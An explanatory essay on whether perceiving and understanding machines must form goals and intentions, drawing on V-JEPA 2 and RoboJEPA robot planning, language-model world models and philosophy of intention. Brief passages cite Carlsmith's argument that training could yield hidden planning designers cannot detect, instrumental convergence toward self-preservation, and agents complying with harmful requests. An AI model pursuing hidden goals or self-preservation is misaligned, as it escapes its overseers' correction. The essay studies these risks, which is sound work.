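# Whether machines that perceive and understand must also have intentions and initiative

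## The claim and the four forms it takes

Many people assume that a machine that can perceive and understand its surroundings will eventually want things and act on those wants without being told to. This assumption is common in fiction about robots. It also underlies part of the current debate over artificial intelligence (AI), in which researchers disagree about whether very capable machines would pursue their own aims.

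Two hypothetical systems watch a kitchen through a camera. One can work out that the oil in a pan will catch fire if the pan stays on the stove, and it says so to anyone who asks. The other works out the same thing and turns the stove off without being told to. If the first system kept getting better at seeing and forecasting, would it eventually turn into the second, or would somebody have to add whatever makes the difference?

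Turning off a stove takes no great mind, of course. A cheap thermal cut-off does it, so unasked action does not require understanding. The dispute is about the opposite direction, from understanding to action, and the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A machine perceives: it takes in information about its surroundings in a form that represents how things are there.
2. A machine that perceives well enough comes to understand: it has a model of some part of the world that supports prediction, explanation and answers to "what if" questions.
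3. A machine that understands forms intentions: commitments to courses of action that persist, guide its further planning and exclude incompatible options.
4. A machine with intentions acts on its own initiative, that is, without anyone telling it to.

The disputed step is from 2 to 3. Some people doubt that present machines get as far as 2, but they can still ask what would follow if one did. The step from 3 to 4 is shorter, because an intention is already a commitment to act, but it is not automatic. A butler, for example, may firmly intend to do only what his employer asks. The step from 2 to 3 also has an unstated stage, the having of goals. A goal is a state of affairs that a system's choices are organised to bring about. Intentions normally serve goals, so most of the argument over this step is about whether understanding brings goals with it.

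### What the machines consist of

The word "machine" covers several different things here, and they need separate names. In AI, a model is usually a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units arranged in layers. Numbers called weights determine how strongly one unit affects another. Developers train the network rather than writing the rules by which it works. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, they feed it examples, and whenever it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance.

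The first and biggest stage of training for the large models behind today's chatbots consists mostly of prediction. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word-fragment that could come next. Its error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the one that did come next. The error is small when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Training adjusts the model to reduce this error, and after billions of adjustments the model contains a great deal of information about whatever the text describes. A predictor is a system trained only in this way, to give accurate probabilities or continuations and not to bring about outcomes.

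Prediction works on video too, and here the first of the two kitchen systems already exists in a modest form. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict the hidden parts. The model does not predict missing pixels. It predicts an abstract description of the missing region, which lets it ignore details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction*, have their model predict the whole next frame from the frames so far. The main quantity that their training reduces is the sum, over all the frames of a clip, of

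d( f(x₁, …, xₜ), F(xₜ₊₁) ),

where x₁ to xₜ are the frames seen so far, f is the model in training, F is a fixed image-reading network that describes the frame that really came next, and d is the distance between the forecast and that description. The formula contains no term for what becomes of the kitchen.

Both teams tested their models on EPIC-KITCHENS-100, about 100 hours of video filmed from the cook's point of view in 45 kitchens. As *TAP-JEPA* (2026) describes the task, the model must name an action from a clip that ends before the action begins. The researchers freeze the model, train a small network to read predictions from its output, and measure how often the right action is among the five best guesses, averaged over the kinds of action. When the clip ended one second before the action, V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7 per cent. Yao and colleagues report 45.5 per cent for their own model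 and 38.4 for the later V-JEPA 2.1. So these systems predict a cook's next action, not a fire several minutes away, and they are wrong more often than right. They don't intervene either, but this proves little about what they want, because they have no means of intervening.

In a second experiment, Assran and colleagues used the model to control a robot arm. They trained an additional predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video to forecast what the camera would show after a given movement. The result is a world model in the full sense, an internal representation from which a system can predict how its surroundings will change, whether or not it acts. To have the arm pick up an object, the researchers supplied a picture of the scene they wanted, and a planning procedure looked for movements whose forecast result came close to that picture. The goal came from the researchers, and without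 the picture the system would have had no basis for choosing a movement.

In reinforcement learning, developers let a model produce outputs, score them, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Reinforcement learning is a more obvious source of goals than prediction because it adjusts the weights according to how the model's own outputs turned out, rather than only what came next in the data. The leading language models have typically had both kinds of training, so few of the systems that people now talk to are pure predictors.

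A prompt is the text or other input that a user gives a model, such as a riddle or a page of instructions. On its own, the model responds to the prompt and stops. For longer work, developers use a scaffold, an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools, memory and a task. The scaffold might pass the model a request to book a train, run the web search that the model proposes, add the results to the next prompt, and repeat the process until the ticket is paid for. The model and scaffold together make up an AI agent, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as designed to pursue goals that users often specify in ordinary language.

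It is not obvious where such an agent's goal resides. The task is in the prompt, the repetition comes from the scaffold, and the tendency to keep to the task comes from the model's training. A finding about the model alone may therefore not hold for the agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) lists four differences between the two (inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing) and concludes that nobody has yet shown that the agent's behaviour can be inferred from the model's answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) provides some evidence that it cannot, reporting that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models running as chatbots. Anyone who asks whether "the AI" has goals should first specify whether they mean the model or the agent.

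### Four claims in one sentence

"A machine that understands will have intentions" can mean at least four things, and evidence against one may be irrelevant to the others.

One form, the conceptual claim, is about the meaning of words. It holds that understanding entails having intentions, as being a parent entails having a child, so anything without intentions does not really understand. A coherent description of something that understands but intends nothing would refute the claim, even if no such thing exists. A defender can always reply by narrowing the definition of understanding until only beings with intentions qualify. But the claim then no longer applies to a machine that predicts, explains and answers "what if" questions perfectly well without meeting the narrower definition.

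The training claim is that the training that gives a system understanding also causes it to have goals, even if a system that understands without having goals is conceivable. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) states a cautious version, in which training a sufficiently sophisticated system on something as innocent as predicting text could produce internal computation that makes and executes plans, and the designers might be unable to tell. A system that demonstrably understands a great deal, but shows no goals in its behaviour or when its workings are inspected, would count against the claim. One clear case would refute the claim that training always produces goals, but such a case is hard to find with present methods of inspection. The claim that training usually produces goals, or that it will in larger models, is much harder to refute.

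The competence claim is that no system can do long, hard tasks without wanting something, where "wanting" means only that the system keeps steering towards an outcome when things get in its way. A counterexample would be a system that reliably finishes long and varied tasks, even when surprises arise, although nothing in it is organised around the result. Whether an example refutes the claim can depend on what one counts as the system. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's work with separate modules: one proposes plans, one forecasts their effect on earnings, one predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and one divides the chosen plan into jobs. No single module is trying to raise the company's earnings, but the whole arrangement is. The example therefore counts against the competence claim if one applies the claim to each module, and for it if one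 applies it to the combination. Carlsmith also urges caution about all arguments of this type. People have often reasoned that a machine must need whatever ability humans use for a task, and he thinks such predictions have quite a poor record.

The design claim is a forecast that people will add intentions and initiative to machines that understand, because machines with these traits are useful. It would fail if developers and buyers preferred systems that only answer, for reasons of cost, safety or law. So far the evidence supports the forecast, since the *Singapore Consensus* describes agents as rapidly becoming more powerful and more common. However, developers have mostly added the capacity to pursue a goal that a user supplies, which is less than a standing goal of the machine's own. The design claim is also consistent with the sceptic's main point, because if people have to add intentions,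 then understanding did not bring them. Someone can therefore reject the step from 2 to 3 entirely and still expect machines that act unprompted to become common.

Each of the four claims could be true without the others, but support for one may also support another. Carlsmith gives the example of tables. If people pay for tables and the only affordable wood is flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though no one wants a table for its flammability. Similarly, if the competence claim is true, customers who want machines to do long tasks will get machines that also want things. Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness, ahead of the possibility that goals arise as a by-product, and writes that he would take substantial comfort from learning that planning agents were not uniquely useful.

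### The orthogonality thesis

Discussions of machine goals rely heavily on the orthogonality thesis, which seems to settle the matter. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for itself, while an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it serves another. Under the thesis, an extremely intelligent agent could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach.

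Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated motives, and a mind that urgently desires to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also says the thesis is about what is possible, not what is easy to build. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version, on which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is viable in any environment, from a weak one, on which each such pairing is viable in at least one environment. Its counterexamples depend on the agent's environment, so they affect only the strong version.

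Other critics attack the definition of intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing could itself count as a form of intelligence, which a brilliant counter of sand grains would lack. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) replies to a related objection by arguing that an agent needs a criterion of what makes goals better before it can rank one final goal above another. If a machine that supposedly cares only about paperclips drops them for a worthier aim, then its final goal was always to make paperclips until something worthier came along. This reply counts against the idea that intelligence alone would correct a silly goal, but it assumes that an agent's conduct always follows from some fixed final goal, which a critic need not grant.

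The whole exchange is about which goals can go with intelligence, and the thesis leaves open whether an intelligent system must have a goal at all. Bostrom's graph plots possible agents, each of which has a final goal by construction, so a system with no final goal has no place on it. One could try to count "no goal" as another position on the goal axis, but Bostrom's argument does not support this. It rests on the observation that a search for good plans can serve any goal, which does not settle whether a system could be very good at prediction without having a goal. His companion thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as self-preservation. It also starts from an agent that has a final goal, so it does not settle the question either.

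Skill at planning, which is part of Bostrom's definition, does not give a system a goal either. Carlsmith gives the example of a text predictor that continues a document announcing an excellent business plan. It produces a plan, perhaps a good one, but it is a planner in his sense only if it chooses its words in order to promote some objective.

So you can't tell from someone's view of the orthogonality thesis whether they accept the disputed step. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis and also denies that AI has values of its own. The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the step in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, but his reasons are consistent with Bostrom's thesis. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun also reject it in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), the computer scientist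 Lance Fortnow denies that goal-oriented behaviour in AI is evidence of independent agency. The engineer Eric Drexler disputes the competence claim, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without having goals of its own.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, take the other side in their book, which AI Frontiers summarised in 2025. They accept the inference, mainly as the competence claim. Carlsmith accepts the design claim with reservations and leaves the training claim open.

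## What it is for a machine to perceive and understand

### Grades of perception

A thermostat responds to the temperature of a kitchen, but few people would say that it perceives the kitchen. In an old-fashioned thermostat, cooling air makes a metal strip bend and close a switch. Saying that the thermostat also represents the room as cold would add nothing to this explanation.

A camera sensor does more, because it registers information. The light falling on it varies with the kitchen's layout in such detail that an engineer could work out a good deal about the kitchen from the readings alone. But tree rings carry information about past summers in the same sense, and trees don't perceive the past. In *Perception*, the philosopher Tyler Burge distinguishes perceptual representation from the kind of representation that information theory describes.

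A small pan nearby and a large pan further away can cast exactly the same image, so a visual system cannot tell from the image alone which of them is there. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge holds that perceiving means getting from the pattern of light to the thing that caused it, and that perceptual constancies achieve this. A constancy is an ability to represent an object or property as the same even when the stimulation it causes varies a lot. A white plate still looks white under a yellow lamp, round when tilted, and the same size from across the room. Burge holds that constancies are certainly sufficient for perception, but he only conjectures that they are also necessary.

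Constancy makes error possible. A system that represents the plate as round can be wrong about the plate, while the light on its sensor is neither right nor wrong. Some philosophers reduce this kind of error to practical failure, so that an animal's sensory state is wrong when it fails to serve its biological function. Burge disagrees. An animal whose predator alarm goes off too often may be fitter if the extra alarms make it stronger and more agile, but the false alarms are still false. If he is right that accuracy is separate from usefulness, we can ask whether a machine represents its surroundings correctly without first settling what the machine wants or needs.

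Burge's theory is about animals, though, and draws on their needs. Psychologists explain how a visual system settles on one of an image's many possible causes partly by considering what matters to the animal, such as food, mates and danger. A camera has no such needs, so anyone who applies the constancy test to machines uses Burge's criterion without all of his theory. Some critics also doubt that he has drawn a firm line between sensation and perception even for animals. But the test has the advantage that researchers can measure how far a machine passes it.

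Current video models partly pass this test. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a very simple readout of a model's internal description could recover the distance of each point in a picture, a kind of fact that a flat image leaves open. The error was 0.682 for V-JEPA 2, Meta's video model of June 2025, and 0.307 for its successor. Part of the gain came from a larger model and more training images, and part came from a change in the training. V-JEPA 2 was scored only on its predictions of the hidden regions of a clip, so nothing pushed it to keep local detail about the visible regions. The new version is scored on both. Its descriptions are also stable enough over time to help follow an object through a video.

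Assran and colleagues found that the version of V-JEPA 2 that controls a robot arm was sensitive to the camera's position, so they tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked well. The robot's base was often out of view, and the model then could not reliably infer which direction in the picture corresponded to which direction of movement. People can usually still tell which way to move their hands after they step to one side.

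### Understanding and its tests

Perceiving the pan is different from knowing what will happen to it. One view is that a mind needs a model of the world to make such predictions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces this view to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of external reality and use it to try out alternatives before acting. Five years later, Edward Tolman showed that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked.

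Craik thought that a world model serves action. This may be one reason understanding and initiative seem to belong together, since every creature known to have understanding also has initiative. But how animals use a world model does not settle whether a machine could have one and not use it until somebody asks.

The obvious test of a world model is prediction. A system with a model of the kitchen should be able to predict that the oil will smoke before it burns. But a system could also predict this by matching the scene to similar scenes in its training data. A harder test is to ask what would happen if someone put a lid on the pan, or what would have happened if they had turned the heat down a minute ago. The system then has to work out the effects of a change that people may rarely make. A third test is whether the system can apply its model to new cases, such as a kitchen with a different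 kind of stove. Tolman's rats passed a test of this kind, since they could not have remembered the shortcut from an earlier run.

V-JEPA 2 predicts a cook's next action less accurately the further ahead it has to look. Some of its mistakes are close, as when it recognised that the cook was handling a package but guessed that it held spices instead of tea. When researchers connected it to a language model, the combined system correctly answered 84 per cent of the questions about videos in PerceptionTest. Meta also released three harder tests of whether a model understands how physical things behave, with *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025). The Decoder reported that the model still lagged behind people on these tests. So the model understands some things about the physical world and not others, as people do, though people fail to understand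 different things.

### From watching video to moving an arm

V-JEPA 2 is useful for the question of goals because its makers built it in stages, and we can check at each stage whether the system includes a goal yet.

In the first stage, two networks learn together to predict hidden parts of video clips. An encoder turns the visible parts into a description, which is a long list of numbers, and a predictor uses it to predict the description of the hidden parts. If the encoder gave every clip the same description, every prediction would be perfect and the model would have learned nothing. To prevent this, Assran and colleagues take the correct answers from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which the training error cannot adjust directly. The model trains on about 22 million videos and images. People act in the videos, but the data include no separate record of their actions, so the model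 cannot yet predict what would happen if a robot arm moved in one direction rather than another.

The second stage, training on robot video, adds this ability. The researchers freeze the encoder and cut the recordings, in which people operated the arm by remote control, into four-second clips. For each moment, the new predictor receives a description of the scene, the position of the arm's gripper, and an action, which is a list of seven numbers for how the gripper moves, turns and opens or closes. It uses these to forecast the next frame's description. The researchers also train it to forecast two steps ahead from its own output, so that small errors build up more slowly.

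The recordings include both successful and failed attempts, and the researchers used no labels for whether an attempt succeeded or what the operator was trying to do. The model can learn as much from a fumbled grasp as from a clean one, because both show what follows from a movement. This differs from training a robot by imitation, where the network learns to output the movements that a person made and so picks up a tendency to do what people were doing. The V-JEPA 2 predictor takes movements as input and has no output for selecting them.

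In one test, the arm needed to move 10 centimetres along one axis to reach its target. The predictor's closest forecast to the target was for a movement of about 5 centimetres in the same direction. This is accurate enough if the system can observe the arm again after each movement and correct the error.

### Direction of fit and the planning rule

Philosophers call the difference between a forecast and a target a difference in "direction of fit". In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical. But suppose both say butter and the basket contains margarine. The detective has made a mistake in his list and should correct it, whereas the shopper's list is fine and he should change what is in the basket.

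The two lists have different directions of fit. A belief, like the detective's list, should match the world, and when it doesn't, the belief has to change. A desire is like the shopper's list. A person who wants butter and has none is not mistaken about anything, and the mismatch is a reason to change the world. The inference from understanding to intention has to get from beliefs to desires, and adding more beliefs or making them more accurate does not turn them into desires.

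In V-JEPA 2 both directions appear in the mathematics, and they use the same measure of distance. Write z for the description of the present scene, s for the position of the gripper, a for an action, and P(z, s, a) for the predictor's forecast. During training, the quantity to be reduced is essentially

d( P(z, s, a), z′ ),

where z′ is the description of what really happened next and d is the distance between two descriptions. The action and the outcome are fixed, because they are in the recording, and the training procedure changes the weights of the predictor until its forecasts match. When the robot is working, the quantity to be reduced is

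d( P(z, s, a), g ),

where g is the description of a picture of the scene that somebody wants. Now the weights are fixed and the program varies the action. The planning rule is to choose the action, or series of actions, for which this distance is smallest.

The program finds such an action by trial and error inside the model. It draws 800 candidate movements at random, uses the predictor to forecast the result of each, keeps the candidates whose results are closest to g, and draws new candidates similar to those. After ten rounds, which take 16 seconds, the arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

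The goal enters only at g. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on it. The arm can move left or right, and there are two possible goal pictures, A with the cup on the shelf and B with the cup in the sink. The model forecasts where each movement leads, and the program computes the distances.

| Action | Distance from goal A | Distance from goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Move left | 0.2 | 0.8 |
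| Move right | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If someone supplies picture A, the rule selects the movement to the left, since 0.2 is less than 0.9. If they supply picture B instead, it selects the movement to the right, even though the model and its forecasts are the same. If nobody supplies a picture, the program has no distances to compare, so the rule selects no action, not even staying still, which would also need a score. Giving the two pictures equal weight doesn't help, because the two movements then tie with an average distance of 0.5.

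A better model would make the numbers in the table more accurate. If the old forecasts were wrong, this could change which movement is best for picture A, but it could not determine which column to use. A programmer can, however, set g by accident. If the program filled an empty g with zeros, the arm would move towards whatever scene had the description closest to zeros, and an observer might think it had a strange purpose of its own. So a machine can have a goal that nobody meant it to have, but in this design the goal would still have come from the contents of g and not from the quality of the forecasts.

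### How much of the task the pictures contain

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. The arm always reached a given position. It grasped a cup in 65 per cent of trials and a box in 25 per cent. It picked up the cup and put it down elsewhere in 80 per cent of trials, and did the same with the box in 65 per cent.

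For this last task, however, the researchers supplied three pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The program worked toward the first for 4 time-steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. The researchers therefore provided the final goal and an outline of the plan, including when to move from one part to the next, while the machine found the movements.

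Later systems do more of the task themselves. Mur-Labadia and colleagues report a 20 per cent improvement in grasping with V-JEPA 2.1. A larger change came in October 2026, when Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, described a family of predictors with up to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), more than 25 times as many as in the V-JEPA 2 predictor. They trained these on recordings from 12 kinds of robot and gave the planner a single picture of the final state. The largest model grasped objects in 67 per cent of trials and lifted them in 50 per cent, but it completed only 27 per cent of the trials that required picking up an object and placing it somewhere. The trials differ too much from the earlier ones for an exact comparison, but the low figure suggests that the earlier results depended a good deal on the intermediate pictures.

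Zholus and colleagues also found that abilities appeared in a regular order as the models were trained with more computation. In simulated kitchens, the models first learned to control the arm in space, then to move while holding an object, then to get around an obstacle, and finally to push an object to a target. On the real robot, only models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object. All the models used the same planning rule, but the larger ones predicted more accurately what opening the gripper would do, which could make them look more determined to finish the job.

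The researchers still supplied the goal picture, which they made by running the arm through a preset motion and placing the object by hand. Zholus and colleagues call their predictor "goal-agnostic" and point out that it can serve new goals without further training. This is good evidence that a machine can gain a lot of understanding, in the sense of a world model, while its goals remain a separate input. It is weak evidence about whether goals could arise by themselves inside a large network, because the researchers designed the system to keep goals separate from the predictor and did not look for goals within it.

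### Whether language models have world models

Some people will object that these systems, and especially language models, do not understand anything. On this view, a language model has learned which words tend to follow which, and its answers about hot oil reflect how people write about it. "Stochastic parrots", a phrase Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021, is now the usual label for this suspicion. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, LeCun makes the more technical objection that models which generate text piece by piece lack world models in principle, and he proposed a different architecture for that reason. V-JEPA 2 is an instance of that architecture.

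The best evidence on the other side comes from a network that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They then trained a simple reader to recover the position of the pieces from the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its units as it processes a game. *From Tokens to States* (2026) gives the accuracy as more than 99 per cent. This shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers have altered the activations to see whether the network's predictions change accordingly. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that the internal representation of the board supports predictions even for positions that no legal game could reach. Memorising common sequences of moves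 would not help a network make those predictions.

Othello is a tiny world with exact rules, so the result may not carry over to kitchens. Ordinary language models show some signs of similar structure. *From Tokens to States* cites a finding that Llama-2, a language model from Meta, encodes places and dates in a form that a simple reader can recover, and concludes that such models generally develop internal world models far richer than their training objective requires. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* notes that results have been inconsistent across domains and that even perfect prediction of the next item does not guarantee a perfect internal model. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) lists failures at causal reasoning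 over several steps, at tracking a changing situation, and at handling problems whose structure researchers have altered.

A model may also contain a representation that it cannot use. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) discusses work that raises this possibility and, as its title indicates, finds that a few worked examples in the prompt can lead the model to use the representation. This makes understanding harder to test, because a wrong answer may mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that the prompt did not elicit it.

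Training can make the world model more dependable. *From Word to World* (2025) treats language models as simulators of text-based environments. The model reads a description of a situation and an action, then predicts the next situation. With enough suitable training, the models kept the situation coherent over long stretches and helped other AI agents make safer decisions. The benefits shrank when the training covered too few kinds of behaviour or the environment was too complex.

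On this evidence, language models have world models of some domains, with gaps that are hard to predict. A philosopher who thinks that nothing can understand without acting will want more than this, however accurate the forecasts are. The gaps also leave open the possibility that present machines lack goals of their own only because they don't yet understand enough. This looks wrong for V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA, since an empty g is not a forecasting error and better forecasts would not fill it. Language models are harder to judge because they have no separate place for the goal. What they have learned about the world and any tendencies they picked up in training are mixed together in the same weights.

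## What an intention adds to belief and desire

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) uses the example of exercise to distinguish intending from wanting. A person can know there is a gym on the corner and want to be fitter without intending to go, while someone else may intend to go without wanting to. So even if a machine acquired desires along with its world model, it might still have no intentions.

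### Acting for a reason

In the book that contains the shopping list example, Anscombe proposed that intentional actions differ from everything else people do because the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to them, where the question asks for a reason. The question doesn't apply if the person replies, "I didn't know I was doing it."

Anscombe's best-known example is a man pumping water into the tank of a house. He is moving his arm, working the pump, filling the tank and, because someone has poisoned the water, poisoning the people who live there. These are four descriptions of one action. If he knows about the poison and wants the people dead, each description explains the one before it: he moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison them. If he doesn't know about the poison, he fills the tank intentionally but doesn't intentionally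 poison anyone. His movements are the same in both cases, so a film of them would not show what he intended.

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson described a reason for acting as a desire, in a broad sense, paired with a belief that the action would serve it. For this pair to be the reason someone acted, it must cause the action. A woman who opens a window may want both to cool the room and to annoy her flatmate. If she opens it only to cool the room, that is because only this desire, with its matching belief, caused her to open it. On this theory an intention is not a state of mind beyond belief and desire, so a machine whose beliefs and desires caused its behaviour in the right way would act with intentions.

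Davidson later found a gap in his own theory. In "Intending" (1978), he considers someone who intends to build a squirrel house but has done nothing about it and may never start, so there is no action that a belief and a desire could have caused. He concluded that intending is a kind of judgement. Someone can judge that a cake is worth eating in so far as it is sweet, and still leave it on the plate. Someone who intends to eat it judges, without that qualification, that eating it is the thing to do.

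The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that a judgement of value may not settle what to do. Suppose someone passes two bookshops on the way home, has time for only one, and thinks them equally good. Judging which is better won't determine which one this person visits. They have to choose one and keep to that choice until they reach the turning.

### Bratman's account of plans

Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans, which people usually make early and leave incomplete. A woman who decides on Monday to go to Lisbon on Friday may not yet have chosen a flight or found anyone to feed her cat. In the meantime, her intention affects her thinking in ways that a desire to visit Lisbon would not.

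Once she has formed the intention, she does not reconsider it each time she sees an advertisement for Madrid, though she can change her mind and should if the airline goes on strike. She also has to work out how to get there, and her plan is defective if Friday arrives and she has no ticket. The intention rules out incompatible options too, so when a friend invites her to dinner in London on Friday, she does not weigh dinner against Lisbon from the beginning. On Friday, if nothing important has changed, she goes, whereas a desire to go would have been only one consideration among others.

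Bratman argues that people need intentions because they have little time to think, often least when they have to act, and because they need to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves. A friend can arrange to meet the woman in Lisbon only if she is likely to stick to her decision. An agent that could effortlessly work out the best action at every moment would have much less use for intentions, although it might still need them so that others could rely on it. If people need intentions partly because they can't think everything through, a faster and better-informed mind might need fewer of them, which casts doubt on the idea that intentions come with greater understanding.

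Intentions exclude incompatible options, which also explains why a person can coherently want two things she believes are incompatible but cannot coherently intend both. Suppose the woman believes that she cannot be both in Lisbon and at the dinner. She can still want both, because wanting an option only involves seeing something in its favour. If she intended both, she would buy a plane ticket and promise to bring dessert, knowing that at least one of these preparations would be useless. Her intentions have to be compatible, given what she believes, because she treats each one as settled when she plans the rest.

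Trying to do something also differs from intending to do it. Bratman imagines an ambidextrous player of two video games, each with a missile to guide to a target. The games are linked so that hitting both targets is impossible, and the player knows this. The player can still sensibly aim at both, one with each hand, since this raises the chance of hitting one, but cannot sensibly plan on hitting both. A system can therefore steer towards an outcome, and count as having a goal, without the kind of settled commitment that Bratman calls an intention.

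### Commitment in computer programs

Computer scientists took up Bratman's account within a few years. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque put it into formal logic in "Intention Is Choice with Commitment" (1990). Their central notion is the persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that p if it believes p is not yet true, has chosen that p should become true, and will not drop the goal until it believes that p is true or never will be. In another version, the agent may also drop the goal when the reason for it disappears. An intention to do something is then a persistent goal of having done it in the belief that one was about to do it, so doing it by accident does not fulfil the intention.

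*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* notes that agents on this account need not intend all the side effects they expect. Someone who intends to have a tooth filled may expect it to hurt, but if it doesn't, her intention has still been fulfilled.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned the theory into a design for working programs, the belief-desire-intention architecture, which they described in "BDI Agents" (1995). The program keeps separate records of its beliefs, desires and intentions, along with a queue of events, such as sensor readings and requests. It then repeats a loop:

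1. It reads the queue and generates options, which are courses of action that suit the events and its present beliefs.
2. It deliberates, which means selecting some of the options.
3. It adds the selected options to its intentions.
4. It carries out a step of what it intends.
5. It takes in new events.
6. It drops the desires and intentions that it has fulfilled, and those that it now believes impossible.

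Suppose a delivery robot receives a request to bring tea to the fourth floor. It has one plan that uses the lift and another that uses a ramp. It selects the lift and sets off. When a sensor detects that the lift is out of order, the robot drops that plan but keeps the goal of delivering the tea, then selects the ramp.

The robot's desires come from people. In practical systems of this kind, programmers write a library of plans and specify which events and conditions make each plan available. Each goal is part of the program's starting state, a request, or a subgoal created by a plan. The program chooses among these by deliberating, but no step in the loop derives a final goal from beliefs alone. The program can therefore have commitments that do much of what Bratman describes without originating any of its final goals.

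Programmers also decide how readily an agent gives up an intention. Rao and Georgeff distinguished three kinds of agent. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up when success looks impossible, and an open-minded agent gives up when it no longer has the goal. In experiments that David Kinny and Georgeff published in 1991, agents that rarely reconsidered their intentions did well in a simulated world that changed slowly, while agents that reconsidered more often did better when it changed fast.

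More recently, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2024) used causal models to define the intention with which an agent acts, with no need for a separate store of intentions. These models show how the agent's decision affects other things and how those affect what it is trying to maximise. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if, had that outcome been certain whatever it did, some other decision would have served the agent at least as well.

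For example, suppose a machine that watches a stove loses 10 points for a fire and 2 for a late dinner. Leaving the stove on will cause a fire and turning it off will make dinner late, so the machine turns it off. If something else had made a fire impossible, the machine would have lost no points by leaving the stove on, and it would have done so. Preventing the fire was therefore part of its reason for turning the stove off. The switch also clicks and wakes the cat. If the cat had been certain to wake anyway, the machine would still have lost 10 points by leaving the stove on and would still have turned it off, so it did not intend to wake the cat.

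Ward and colleagues use their definition to infer what language models and reinforcement learning agents intend from how they behave. The definition captures the reason behind a particular action, which is what Anscombe and Davidson wanted to explain. It does not require anything to persist over time, so a machine could satisfy it at every moment without ever keeping to a plan.

### Two ways of deciding whether a machine has intentions

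Applying any of these definitions to a real system requires evidence about that system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no established way to reliably attribute even goals to agents. Philosophers have mostly proposed examining either an agent's behaviour or its internal workings.

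The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system really has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent that does what its beliefs and desires recommend. Philosophers call this kind of view interpretationism. Dennett called treating a system this way taking the intentional stance. We can predict what an alarm clock will do without this stance, from its physics or, more easily, from its design, since its makers built it to ring at a set time.

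In "intentional stance", "intentional" is a technical term that covers beliefs and desires as well as intentions. Successfully predicting a system's behavior from that stance therefore does not by itself show that the system has commitments in Bratman's sense. Showing that would require successful predictions that belief and desire alone do not give, for instance that the system will stay with the bookshop it has chosen after learning that the other one is slightly better.

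According to representationalism, which Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended, a system has an intention only if it contains something that represents the intended action and plays the role of an intention in producing behaviour. The role matters because a system can represent an intention that is not its own. Someone reading a crime novel, for example, represents the murderer's plan without intending to carry it out. Similarly, *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that a model which predicts text may come to represent what the author was trying to do.

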